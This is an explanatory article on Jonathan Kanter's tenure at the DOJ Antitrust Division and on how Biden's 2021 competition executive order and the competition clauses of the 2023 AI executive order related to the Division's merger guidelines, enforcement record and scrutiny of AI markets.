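# Jonathan Kanter and the White House executive orders on competition and on AI

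## The competition order of July 2021 and the office Kanter took up

Jonathan Kanter is an American antitrust lawyer who led the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice from November 2021 to December 2024. Two executive orders by President Joe Biden related to his work: Executive Order 14036 of 9 July 2021, on competition across the economy (the competition order), and Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on artificial intelligence (the AI order). The White House announced Kanter's nomination on 20 July 2021, eleven days after Biden signed the competition order. The Senate confirmed him by 68 votes to 29 on 16 November, and he took the oath the same day.

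By then he had practised antitrust law for more than twenty years. His Senate questionnaire, *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees*, lists two years as a government antitrust attorney from 1998, then three large law firms and, from September 2020, a small firm of his own. His clients had included Microsoft and Yelp, both adversaries of Google. His interest in large technology companies predated the competition order. The questionnaire also lists many talks and articles about them, including a 2009 discussion of Google's advertising agreement with Yahoo, a 2016 opinion piece in the *New York Times* titled "Don't Hand Our TVs Over to Google" and a 2017 panel on "winner take all" platforms. The senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2021), called him "a forceful critic of big tech companies" in *Grassley Opening Remarks at Hearing on Nominations*.

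### The Division, the FTC and the statutes

As Assistant Attorney General, Kanter headed the Antitrust Division, which enforces the antitrust laws for the Justice Department. He answered to Attorney General Merrick Garland, a member of the cabinet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Lina Khan then chaired, is an agency outside the Justice Department. The two agencies share civil antitrust enforcement and divide investigations between them, but only the Division prosecutes antitrust crimes.

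Both agencies work from old and broadly worded statutes. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids collusion between firms (section 1) and monopolization by a single firm (section 2). Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. These prohibitions cover buyers as well as sellers. An employer that dominates a local labor market, for example, can hold down wages much as a monopolist holds up prices, a power economists call monopsony. To block a merger or break up a company, the Division has to sue and persuade a federal judge.

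### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive that a President uses to manage the executive branch. Richards (2021), in the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders*, pointed out that the Constitution does not address such orders and that no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Lawyers nevertheless accept the power as inherent in the office. According to *Executive Orders*, a separate Congressional Research Service guide to how presidents issue, modify and revoke them, an order has the force of law only if it rests on power that the Constitution gives the President or that Congress has delegated to him.

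A President can tell a department how to use the discretion a statute leaves it, but he cannot change the statute. Biden could not outlaw a merger that the Clayton Act permits or lower the Division's burden of proof in court.

The closing section of *Executive Order 14036* (Biden, 2021) made the whole order subject to "applicable law", left each agency's statutory authority unchanged, and created no right that a private party could enforce against the government. A farmer or a small software company that thought the Antitrust Division had ignored the order could not sue to enforce it. A later President could also revoke the order by signing a new one, as Donald Trump did in 2025.

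### What Biden asked for

Section 1 of the order is a broad statement of policy. Biden wrote that decades of consolidation had weakened competition in farming, hospitals, broadband, banking and container shipping, and that federal inaction had contributed. He also wrote that a small number of dominant internet platforms use their power to shut out new entrants, extract monopoly profits and gather intimate personal information. He committed his administration to enforcing the antitrust laws against excessive concentration and the harms of monopoly and monopsony.

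Biden's stated concerns about new technologies included serial mergers, the purchase of young competitors before they become a threat, the aggregation of data, the surveillance of users, and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it and so harder for a newcomer to dislodge. The order does not mention AI. Citing the Clayton Act and the Supreme Court's 1911 *Standard Oil* decision, Biden also reaffirmed that the government may challenge mergers long after they are completed, a power the Division already had under existing law.

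The breadth of the effort was new. In section 2, Biden set out a whole-of-government approach, meaning that every agency with some power over an industry should use that power to promote competition, through regulation, purchasing or merger review. He listed fourteen such agencies, from the Department of Agriculture to the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railroads. The law firm Morrison Foerster credited the design to Tim Wu, a law professor then working in the White House. The firm wrote in *We (Finally) Have a Senate-Confirmed Leader of the Antitrust Division* that the order "effectively deputizes" more than a dozen agencies to work alongside the Division and the FTC. That is a fair description, though each agency still acted under its own statutes.

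Section 3 concerns cases in which several agencies have authority, such as a merger of two banks. Biden encouraged those agencies to coordinate their investigations, merger reviews and remedies, and to share data. In major transactions they should also seek the views of the Attorney General or the FTC chair and give them "significant consideration". He added that these views do not displace an agency's own judgment under its own statute, so the Division gained a stronger claim to be heard by other regulators but no veto over their decisions.

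The requests that touched the Division most directly stand in section 5, paragraphs (b) to (f). There Biden encouraged the Attorney General to do five things:

- enforce the antitrust laws "fairly and vigorously", a request he also made to the FTC and to other agencies that enforce the Clayton Act;
- review, together with the FTC, the merger guidelines, the document in which the two agencies explain how they judge mergers, and consider revising them (they did so in 2023);
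- consider, with the Secretary of Commerce, revising the government's position on patents and antitrust, in particular a 2019 policy statement on patents that a technical standard makes unavoidable and that their owners have promised to license on fair terms;
- review how the government oversees bank mergers and adopt a plan for its "revitalization" within 180 days, in consultation with the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators;
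- consider, again with the FTC, revising guidance of October 2016 that warns human resources staff against colluding with other employers over wages.

The guidelines cover horizontal mergers, which are between competitors, and vertical mergers, which are between a company and its supplier or customer. They do not bind courts, so the agencies could rewrite them without Congress.

Elsewhere in section 5, Biden required other departments to consult the Attorney General on three reports. The Treasury had 120 days to report on competition in beer, wine and spirits, and 180 days to report on how weak competition affects labor markets. The Commerce Department had a year to report on the market for mobile apps. The Secretary of Transportation also had to consult the Attorney General about how their departments could work together to keep air travel competitive.

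### "Encouraged" and "shall"

Section 5 requires some cabinet secretaries to act but only encourages the Attorney General to act on antitrust. Biden wrote that the Secretary of Health and Human Services "shall" publish a proposed rule on over-the-counter hearing aids within 120 days, and that the Secretary of Transportation "shall" propose a rule on refunds for delayed baggage within 45 days. In all five antitrust requests to the Attorney General, Biden used "encouraged" instead, including the request to adopt a bank merger plan, the only one with a deadline. In three of the five, he asked the Attorney General only to "consider" a revision.

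The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because many of the commands to cabinet departments are only commands to consider something. The Secretary of Agriculture "shall" consider new rules on the treatment of poultry farmers, for example, but he is free to decide against them. Biden also applied the stronger verb to the Attorney General when he instructed the heads of all agencies to consider using their powers to further the order's policies.

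Biden gave no reason for the softer wording. Three of the five requests are also addressed to the FTC chair, and their wording may reflect presidents' traditional reluctance to give direct orders to independent commissions. The request on patents is addressed to the Attorney General and another cabinet member, and the one on bank mergers to the Attorney General alone. The wording of those two probably reflects the Justice Department's tradition of making law enforcement decisions independently of the White House.

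Nobody could enforce either kind of instruction in court, but the choice of verb still mattered inside the government. A department that missed a mandatory deadline had disobeyed the President, whereas the Division could have left its merger guidelines alone without disobeying anyone. Because the Division also needed no permission from Biden to sue a monopolist or revise its own guidance, the fact that it later did something on his list is weak evidence that it acted because of the list.

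### The Competition Council

Biden set up the White House Competition Council to keep the agencies making progress. The director of the National Economic Council, the President's chief economic policy aide, chaired it. Its members included the Attorney General, the secretaries of the Treasury, Defense, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Health and Human Services, and Transportation, and the official who oversees federal regulation. The chair also had to invite the heads of the FTC and four other regulators to take part, as far as their statutes allowed.

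Kanter had no seat of his own on the Council. Each member had 30 days to name a senior official to coordinate with the Council and oversee the department's work on competition. That deadline fell in early August 2021, before the Senate had held a hearing on Kanter's nomination. The Council was to meet twice a year unless its chair thought a meeting unnecessary, which was too seldom to manage antitrust cases. Its job was to follow up on the tasks in the order, work out how agencies with overlapping powers should cooperate, and identify further administrative steps or legislation.

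Section 4(d) bars the Council from discussing "any current or anticipated enforcement actions". Cabinet secretaries could therefore discuss concentration in meatpacking, but not whether the Division should sue a meatpacker.

Twelve days after Biden signed the order, Garland drew a similar distinction for his whole department. In a memorandum to all personnel (Department of Justice, 2021), he gave Assistant Attorneys General and other senior law enforcement officials primary responsibility for starting and supervising cases. First contacts with the White House about a pending or contemplated case had to be between the department's top officials and the White House Counsel's office, the President or the Vice President. Policy discussions were legitimate, but they too had to begin at a senior level. Garland did not mention the competition order, and he was restating norms that dated back to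 a 1979 memorandum. Under the two documents, the White House could urge Kanter to care about labor markets, but the department still chose the defendants.

### What Kanter told the Senate

Kanter had unusually broad backing when he appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 6 October 2021. Nine former heads of the Division had written in his support, according to Medill on the Hill's *Senate Judiciary Hearing Underscores Bipartisan Support for Antitrust Enforcement* (2021). The committee recorded only one vote against him on 28 October, from the Republican John Cornyn. At the same session, nine Republicans opposed a nominee for district judge.

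His promises at the hearing were close to Biden's themes. He pledged a "vigorous and comprehensive antitrust program" to protect workers, which Bloomberg's *Biden Antitrust Nominee Vows Enforcement to Benefit Workers* linked to the administration's concern about wages. Senators also drew pledges from him on agriculture and drug prices, according to Fox Business' *US Justice Dept antitrust nominee says he is eager to tackle more*. Since the senators chose those subjects, the overlap with the order is better evidence of how widely the concerns had spread than of where Kanter got them.

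When Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, raised the question of politics in enforcement, Kanter replied that "political influence should not be a relevant factor" in deciding whether to bring a case. Competition Policy International's *DOJ Nominee Kanter Says He Plans “Vigorous” Antitrust Enforcement During Hearing* describes the exchange, relaying a *Washington Post* report.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators after the hearing, Kanter did not mention the competition order, even when the questions concerned subjects Biden had listed. Three senators asked about the 2020 vertical merger guidelines, which the FTC had abandoned in September by a vote of 3 to 2. He told each of them that he would work with the Division's career attorneys to assess whether changes were necessary. When Thom Tillis asked about the 2019 patent statement, Kanter promised to consult the agencies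 that had signed it. Tillis noted that the Division's acting head, Richard Powers, had announced a rethink of patents and antitrust in June 2021, a month before Biden requested one.

Many of the written answers do little more than promise vigorous enforcement, but those on labor markets are more specific. Lee asked what legal framework would justify antitrust cases on behalf of workers, and Kanter relied entirely on statute. He wrote that sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act reach conduct that harms workers, and that section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers that create or increase employers' monopsony power. He came closest to the whole-of-government approach when he told Tillis that the Division should share its expertise on competition and on particular industries with other federal agencies.

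The order's deadline for the Treasury's report on alcohol fell ten days before Kanter took the oath. Its 180-day deadline for a plan on bank mergers was 5 January 2022, his fiftieth day in office.

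## How the Division carried out the competition order, 2021 to 2024

Of Biden's five requests to the Attorney General, the Division acted first on the one about merger guidelines. Biden had not yet nominated Kanter when he signed the order on 9 July 2021. That day, Richard Powers, the Division's acting head, and Lina Khan of the FTC issued a joint statement promising to review the guidelines soon. PYMNTS's *FTC, DOJ to Review If Merger Rules Overly Permissive* quotes their statement that the existing guidelines "deserve a hard look to determine whether they are overly permissive". The timing suggests that the White House had told both agencies about the order in advance.

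### Writing the merger guidelines

Kanter took over the review, and on 18 January 2022, two months after he was sworn in, he and Khan opened a public inquiry into the horizontal guidelines of 2010 and the vertical guidelines of 2020. They received more than 5,000 comments and held four listening sessions, on food and agriculture, health care, media and entertainment, and technology. Kanter said in a December 2024 speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Farewell Address*, that in 2022 the Division also read every merger decision by the Supreme Court or a federal court of appeals. He concluded that the old guidelines "had diverged from the current state of the law".

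The two agencies published a draft on 19 July 2023 and gave the public 60 days to comment. The White House Competition Council met for the fifth time that day, and Courthouse News described the draft as the focus of the meeting. The White House (2023) said that the agencies had "answered President Biden's call to action". In *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting of the White House Competition Council*, Biden (2023) also connected the draft with what he had said about bad mergers when he signed the order.

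The agencies described the same event differently. The press release from the FTC (2023) carries statements by Khan, Garland and Kanter, none of which mentions the order. Kanter said the guidelines needed revising because competition "looks different than it did 50 — or even 15 — years ago". The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Release 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023), which announced the final text on 18 December 2023, does not mention the order either. Kanter and Khan wanted judges to follow the guidelines, and may have left the order out because a President's request gives judges no reason to do so.

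The agencies received more than 30,000 comments and held three workshops between the draft and final versions of the merger guidelines. They cut the thirteen principles to eleven, mainly by folding the separate one on vertical mergers into a broader one about rivals' access to products they need, and by dropping a catch-all at the end. They also softened the headings, changing "mergers should not" to "mergers can violate the law when". Biden had asked them only to consider revising the guidelines. They met that request in full, replacing both existing sets with a single document twenty-nine months later.

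### What the guidelines changed

The most concrete change concerns market concentration, which the agencies measure with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market, which gives large firms extra weight, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares.

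Under the 2010 guidelines from the Department of Justice and the FTC, a market was moderately concentrated between 1,500 and 2,500 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and highly concentrated above 2,500. The agencies presumed that a merger was likely to enhance market power only if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. In 2023 they lowered those figures to 1,800 and 100, the levels in their 1992 guidelines. They also extended the presumption to mergers that left the merged firm with more than 30 percent of the market and raised the index by more than 100.

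In a market of seven firms with shares of 25, 20, 15, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the index is 625 + 400 + 225 + (4 × 100) = 1,650. If the firm with 15 percent buys one of those with 10, the index rises by 2 × 15 × 10 = 300, to 1,950. Under the 2023 text the agencies should presume this merger unlawful, because 1,950 is above 1,800 and 300 is above 100. The merged firm's 25 percent share would not trigger the second route. Under the 2010 text the merger falls in the moderately concentrated band, where there is no presumption, but the agencies wrote that a rise of more than 100 could raise significant concerns and often warranted scrutiny.

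The Division could have challenged the same merger before 2023. If the judge accepts the lower thresholds, though, the Division can open with the market shares and leave the companies to rebut the presumption with evidence that competition will survive. The practical effect may be modest, since the mergers that the agencies take to court have usually involved much higher concentration.

In the 2010 merger guidelines, the agencies described preventing market power as the "unifying theme". The Congressional Research Service (2024) found that the July 2023 draft dropped this emphasis in favor of a more general notion of harm to competition. The final text also has principles on mergers between employers who compete for workers, on platforms, on purchases of minority stakes, and on series of small acquisitions, which the agencies may judge as a whole. In the order, Biden had named monopsony,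 serial mergers and dominant internet platforms as concerns. The guidelines therefore overlap closely with the order, although Kanter and Khan had held similar views for years.

### The dispute over old cases

For the first time, the agencies cited court decisions in merger guidelines. Critics objected that many of these were Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, such as *Brown Shoe* (1962) and *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), in which the Court accepted a large increase in concentration as evidence of harm. Kanter answered them at a public discussion with Khan in October 2023, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *A Conversation with FTC Chair Lina Khan and DOJ Assistant Attorney General* (2023). He asked the audience whether lawyers should stop citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation ruling. "Supreme Court cases don't expire", he said. He added that Congress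 had strengthened the merger law in 1950, so the leading interpretations naturally dated from the years just afterwards. The moderator, Bill Baer, a former head of the Division, recalled that one of Kanter's colleagues had found 50 merger decisions from the previous ten years that cited the old cases.

That is a good answer to the charge that the agencies relied on obsolete law, but a weaker one to the concern that they read the old cases with too little regard for later decisions. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court held that market shares may mislead, and appeals courts have since given companies ample room to rebut market-share evidence. The Mercatus Center's *Decoding the 2023 FTC and DOJ Merger Guidelines* makes the related argument that some of the theories in the new text closely resemble ones the agencies had recently lost on in court.

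In his farewell address, Kanter replied that nine court cases had cited the guidelines in their first year, "all favorable". His note names three examples, two brought by the FTC and one by Pennsylvania, so none was a Division case. A favorable citation also does not necessarily mean that the new text changed the outcome. Still, judges clearly had not shunned the guidelines the way some critics had expected.

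### Patents, banks and hiring

The request on patents had the quickest result. In a 2019 statement, the Division, the Patent and Trademark Office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had said that owners of standards patents could seek court orders to keep infringing products off the market, even after promising to license on fair terms. In December 2021 the three agencies published a draft that was less favorable to such orders. On 8 June 2022 they withdrew the 2019 statement without adopting the draft, and the Division said it would review patent owners' conduct case by case. The withdrawal met Biden's request that the Attorney General consider a revision, but it left companies that wanted to know the government's position without one.

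The Division missed the 5 January 2022 deadline on bank mergers by more than two years and eight months. In December 2021 it was still asking for public comments. *Two years later* (2023), a survey of the order's results by the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarizes a November 2022 report on financial technology firms in which the Treasury backed the review, so the review was evidently still unfinished then. On 17 September 2024 the Division withdrew from its 1995 bank merger guidelines, which relied heavily on banks' shares of local deposits. It announced that it would apply the 2023 merger guidelines to banks, with a supplement on banking. These changes were the substance of what Biden wanted.

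The replacement for the 2016 guidance on hiring and pay came out after Kanter had left the Division. Hogan Lovells noted that, according to a Treasury report of March 2022, the Division and the FTC were already revising the guidance. The two agencies had come to think that employers who exchange pay data can hold down wages even when the data are supposedly anonymous. Kanter handed the Division to his deputy, Doha Mekki, on 20 December 2024, and she and the FTC published the new guidelines on 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office. The agencies presumably did most of the work under Kanter, but it is hard to see why it took nearly three years.

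### Cooperation with other agencies

Biden had also wanted the antitrust enforcers to share what they knew with the rest of the government. Kanter testified to a House subcommittee on 14 November 2023 that the Division had signed six agreements with agencies that oversee labor, agriculture, transportation, health care and banking, and had sent nine public comments to other agencies (Kanter 2023, *Statement of Jonathan Kanter*). It had also contributed to five reports that Biden had requested from other departments, including the three on which they had to consult the Attorney General. Those three all came out late: the report on alcohol in February 2022, the one on labor markets that March, and the one on mobile apps in February 2023.

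The partnership with the Department of Agriculture went furthest. In February 2022 the two departments opened farmerfairness.gov, where farmers and ranchers can anonymously report unfair practices by livestock and poultry companies. They then signed an agreement on handling the complaints. They also investigated poultry processors that had exchanged information about plant workers' pay, and the resulting settlements included more than $90 million in restitution. Kanter did not say how many complaints the portal had received or whether any had led to a case.

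Under a second agreement, the Division and the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services refer possible violations to each other and train each other's staff. The inspector general can exclude offenders from federal health programs, a penalty that antitrust law does not provide. A health care complaint portal followed in April 2024. In August 2024 the Division and the FTC signed an agreement with the Department of Labor and the National Labor Relations Board about how mergers affect workers.

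The Competition Council most clearly influenced the Division's work through the Strike Force on Unfair and Illegal Pricing. Biden announced it at a Council meeting on 5 March 2024, and the Division and the FTC led it jointly. Its subjects included groceries, prescription drugs, housing and financial services, all of which voters were unhappy about in an election year. It held its first public meeting that August. The strike force gave its members no new legal powers, and Kanter did not mention it in his farewell address.

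None of these projects was on Biden's list of requests to the Attorney General. The agreements fit his general call for agencies to coordinate, and the portal fits his concern about meatpackers, but the departments could have created all of them without an order.

Business groups disliked the effort. Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce criticized the Council's measures in 2023 as a "Washington-knows-best approach" that would raise prices, Courthouse News reported. Others doubted that the agencies had the authority to act as they did. When Andrew Ferguson, Khan's successor at the FTC, attacked "top-down competition regulations" in August 2025, Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, replied that agencies had been "reviving dormant statutory powers granted by Congress" (Common Dreams, 2025). The objection about authority was a serious one against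 the FTC, whose ban on non-compete clauses a federal judge in Texas struck down in August 2024. It is much weaker against the Division, which issued no such rule and had to prove its cases in court.

### The enforcement record

The remaining request, to enforce the law "fairly and vigorously", is too vague for anyone to establish whether the Division met it. Kanter offered figures in his November 2023 testimony:

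- Over the previous two years, the Division had identified nearly two dozen mergers that threatened competition and challenged eight of them in court.
- Companies had notified the government of nearly 4,700 deals in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, which ran from October 2021 to September 2023.
- The Division had obtained forty criminal convictions in two years, and had conducted more criminal grand jury investigations in fiscal year 2023 than in any of the past 30 years.
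- Fifteen directors had resigned from eleven boards because they also served a competitor, which section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids. (At Brookings, five weeks earlier, Kanter had put the number at "nearly 20".)

The Division thus objected to about one notified deal in 200, though it shared the reviewing with the FTC. This supports Vaheesan's view that the Biden administration was not unduly hostile to mergers. Kanter's favorite measure of success, however, was that companies had stopped proposing the worst deals. If he was right, a count of challenges understates how much the Division interfered. But deals that were never proposed can't be counted, and rising interest rates also discouraged mergers from 2022.

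Several of Kanter's best-known victories came in cases filed before he took office. The Division sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, under Trump. It sued to stop an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue in September 2021, and sued to stop the merger of the publishers Penguin Random House and Simon & Schuster two weeks before Kanter took office. His lawyers tried and won all three cases. In the publishing case, the judge blocked the merger because it would have reduced competition for authors' work, the first such win on monopsony grounds.

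Critics focused on the Division's defeats. In 2022 judges refused to stop UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare, U.S. Sugar from buying Imperial Sugar, and Booz Allen Hamilton from buying a rival intelligence contractor. At Brookings, Baer told Kanter that the press saw the two agencies as losing "left and right". Kanter replied, "It's wrong", and cited the victories over publishers and airlines and the deals that companies had dropped. He conceded that there had been losses but did not name any.

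His record in criminal cases about workers was worse. In his farewell address he said the Division had shown courts that a conspiracy against workers is a form of price fixing or bid rigging, and he cited four prosecutions. The judges in those cases accepted the legal theory, but juries acquitted the defendants of the antitrust charges in three of them, and the judge did so in the fourth. The Division's success was a 2022 guilty plea by a health care staffing company in Las Vegas that had fixed the pay of school nurses. Kanter had told the Brookings audience that the Division needed to learn how to explain to juries the harm done to workers.

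The Agri Stats case draws on the same idea about shared information as the worker guidance. Agri Stats collects detailed figures on prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sells the industry reports based on them. On 28 September 2023 the Division sued the company in federal court in Minnesota under section 1 of the Sherman Act, alleging that processors used the reports to restrict supply and raise prices. Several states joined the suit. The judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2024, and it was still awaiting trial when Kanter left. Biden had complained in the order about concentration in agriculture, but he had not asked for this case, and it would have been improper under Garland's rules for him to do so.

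### What Kanter said about the order

While in office, Kanter tended to credit the order with improving cooperation between agencies, but not to mention it when he explained his enforcement of the law. He told the House subcommittee that the order "supports the Antitrust Division's collaboration with other executive agencies". In the same testimony, he justified the new merger guidelines by pointing to how much the economy had changed, and did not connect them with Biden.

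At Brookings, Khan brought up the order in her first answer and spoke of a "whole of government effort". Kanter mentioned it once, in half a sentence, alongside the support he had received from Garland. He did not mention the Competition Council in that discussion, in the House testimony or in the farewell address. Lael Brainard, who chaired the Council, had made a similar distinction in May 2023. In *Remarks as Prepared by NEC Director and White House Competition Council Chair* (Brainard, 2023), she described the order as Biden's instruction to the whole government, and the choice of Khan and Kanter as a separate step to strengthen the "cops on the beat".

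Kanter paid his fullest tribute to the order in his farewell address. Under the heading "Whole of Government", he recalled that Biden had established the approach by executive order (which he misdated to June 2021) and said, "We took that mandate to heart". His main example was the work with the Department of Agriculture. Earlier in the speech, he had said that the mandate for antitrust enforcement itself came "from the public".

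## The competition clauses of the AI order and Kanter's work on AI markets, 2023 and 2024

Kanter spoke about competition in AI more than seven months before Biden signed the AI order. In March 2023, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he called AI technologies "just tools" and said the Division had hired data scientists to help it understand them, according to PYMNTS's *DOJ’s Kanter Sets His Eyes On AI* (2023).

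On 27 March he and Khan hosted their annual summit for competition enforcers at the Justice Department. Khan warned that machine learning depends on huge amounts of data and storage, and that enforcers had to make sure it was "not just another site for big companies to become bigger". Bloomberg Law's *FTC Reviewing Competition, Deception in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) carried her remarks the same day. Kanter added that AI was "inherently dependent on scale" and that such markets often have "deep moats and barriers to entry" (moats are lasting advantages that keep rivals out), as Robertson reported in *The US government is gearing up for an AI antitrust fight*. He seems to have said this in discussion, because his prepared speech, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Opening Remarks*, has only one sentence on AI, in which he calls himself "incredibly hopeful".

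### What Biden asked for

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) mostly covers safety, security, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. In section 2(b), a statement of policy, he wrote that a competitive AI market requires "stopping unlawful collusion" and addressing dominant firms' use of "semiconductors, computing power, cloud storage, and data" to disadvantage competitors. The concern is that some companies supplying these inputs also compete with their customers. For example, a cloud provider with its own AI models could charge rival developers more or serve them last when chips are scarce.

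Section 5.3(a) required the head of each agency "developing policies and regulations related to AI" to use existing powers to promote competition, including by addressing concentrated control of key inputs. This requirement did not apply to the FTC, because section 3(a) excluded independent regulatory agencies from the definition of "agency". Biden singled out the FTC, but for that reason only "encouraged" it to consider using its powers, including its power to make rules.

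The Justice Department counts as an agency, so the instruction covered Garland to the extent that his department made AI policy. Yet Biden named neither the Attorney General nor the Antitrust Division in section 5.3. In section 7.1, by contrast, he told the Attorney General to have the head of the Civil Rights Division convene federal civil rights offices within 90 days. Kanter received no comparable task. Biden gave no reason, but the competition order already covered vigorous enforcement, and "policies and regulations" is an awkward description of the Antitrust Division's work, which is mostly investigating companies and suing them.

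Biden also created a White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work. *The AI Executive Order and Antitrust Enforcement* (2023), a law firm's commentary in The National Law Review, remarked that the council's membership "curiously omits" the Division and the FTC. The FTC had no seat, although the council's chair could invite it. The remark is misleading about the Division, however. Section 12(c) gives a seat to the Attorney General or his designee, so Garland could have sent Kanter.

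### What the named agencies did

Biden gave firmer instructions to two bodies with no role in antitrust enforcement. Section 5.3(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to use the chip subsidies Congress approved in 2022 to help small firms. The Secretary was to open membership of a new National Semiconductor Technology Center to startups, set up mentoring, and give small companies more access to equipment, data and chip designs. Commerce formally established the center in February 2024, with a nonprofit called Natcast to run it.

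In this clause, Biden mentioned only datasets that the government's own chip research programs collect or share. He did not ask any dominant firm to hand over its data. The National Law Review therefore read too much into the clause when it suggested that it might revive the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which a monopolist may have to give rivals access to something they cannot do without.

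Under sections 5.3(c) and (d), the Small Business Administration had to steer existing grants toward AI, check whether its loan programs covered the cost of adopting AI, and publicize them. The only sum Biden mentioned was up to $2 million in prize money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier that year that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. These measures might help a small company use AI but could hardly help it compete with OpenAI.

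A clause outside section 5.3 did more to widen access to computing power. In it, Biden told the National Science Foundation to start a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which would provide researchers with computing power and data. The foundation launched the pilot in January 2024, partly with contributions from Nvidia and Microsoft, so academics still depended in part on the companies that controlled these scarce inputs.

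The FTC adopted no rule on competition in AI, but in January 2024 it opened a study of the partnerships that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, had formed with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. It used a power it has had since 1914 to demand information from companies. FTC staff published their findings a year later, three days before Biden left office. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant rights to revenue and some exclusivity. They also warned that the deals could limit other firms' access to computing resources and engineers, and make it costly for a developer to change cloud provider.

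The government's large purchases gave the White House more leverage. Section 10.1(d) required the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal spending, to bring AI contracts into line with its guidance on AI. To promote competition, the office advised agencies in March 2024 not to entrench incumbent suppliers, and that September it told them to seek contract terms that would let them move their data and models to another supplier. But the September rules applied to contracts put out to bid from late March 2025, two months after Biden's term ended.

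### Kanter's argument at Stanford

Kanter spoke most clearly about the AI order in his November 2023 testimony to the House, two weeks after Biden signed it. He said that competition must survive in "the hardware, interfaces, and data" behind AI, and in uses such as medical diagnosis and manufacturing. He presented this as the Division's own view, which the order "confirms", and that was fair given what he had said in March. He then said the Division was responding by hiring data scientists, which it had begun doing before the order.

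On 30 May 2024 the Division and Stanford University held a workshop on competition in AI. The prepared text of Kanter's speech there, *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Remarks*, is the fullest version of his case. He began with three antitrust cases that, in his account, had opened markets to new companies: the breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T, and the 2001 victory over Microsoft. He then gave his reasons for concern about AI.

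Kanter was concerned that AI needs massive amounts of data and computing power, and that companies that already dominate digital markets have both. Network effects could then lock in their lead. He also thought these companies had a strong motive to control a technology that might otherwise displace them.

Kanter's most original argument was about the people whose work AI companies use. Generative AI draws on writing, art and journalism, so the companies that train models are in effect buyers of creative work. A newspaper can sell its archive to the highest bidder if several of these companies compete for it, but if only one matters, that company can set the price. Kanter warned of "monopsony power on levels we have never seen before" and asked what incentive future writers and artists would have. He extended the point to doctors and patients, whose health data also go into models.

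The Division had already won on a similar theory when it stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster. But a publisher has to buy a manuscript before printing it, while AI companies maintain that copyright law lets them train on many works without paying. If the companies are right, more competition among them would do little for authors. Kanter partly acknowledged this when he said that competition would have to act "in concert with the IP system".

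He ended by saying that, under the Sherman and Clayton Acts, price-fixing by rivals is illegal "whether or not an algorithm assists" and monopolizing a market for creative work is illegal whether or not a language model is involved. The text mentions neither the competition order nor the AI order, though Biden had addressed the same subject in section 5.3 of the AI order seven months earlier.

### Were AI markets too young to police?

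The main objection was that AI companies were competing hard and regulators might do more harm than good. At a Washington event in April 2024, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned regulators to "be careful not to fight the last war", according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). Two Republican members of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, made a related point about their own agency in January 2025, writing that rushing to regulate AI "could strangle this nascent technology in its cradle", White & Case noted. But they also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling AI innovators.

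Kanter replied that early competition may not last. In a June 2024 interview summarized by the law firm Mintz (2024), he promised to examine "monopoly choke points" in AI "with urgency". He feared the industry was "at the high-water mark of competition, not the floor".

That fear has a sound economic basis, because training a leading model is very expensive while serving one more customer is cheap, so a company's average cost falls as it grows. The case for network effects is weaker. In May 2025, the technology analyst Benedict Evans said he saw no network or winner-takes-all effect among the leading AI companies, only access to enormous amounts of capital, according to Fortune (2025). A need for capital can also leave a market with few competitors, but it isn't an antitrust violation. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the Division must show that a company gained or kept its monopoly by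 improper means.

Kanter's historical examples don't quite settle the matter either. The government defeated Standard Oil, AT&T and Microsoft when each was already a well-established monopolist, so the three cases offer little guidance on when to step into a new market. But the objection applies mainly to lawsuits and rules, and the Division under Kanter mostly studied AI developers and chipmakers and sued none of them over their AI business.

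### The joint statement and the inquiries

On 23 July 2024, Kanter, Khan, and the heads of the British and EU competition authorities issued a joint statement on generative AI. They listed three risks: concentrated control of key inputs, large companies extending their existing power into AI, and partnerships that let those companies steer potential rivals. They favored fair dealing, systems that work together, and choice for customers and creators.

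The phrase "concentrated control of key inputs" also appears in section 5.3(a) of Biden's order, so the order may have influenced the wording. The idea was older, though. FTC staff had warned in June 2023 that large technology companies might restrict access to data and computing power, according to the law firm Skadden (2023). Enforcers from the G7 countries had discussed AI in Tokyo in November 2023, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights*. The order did not bind the British and EU authorities.

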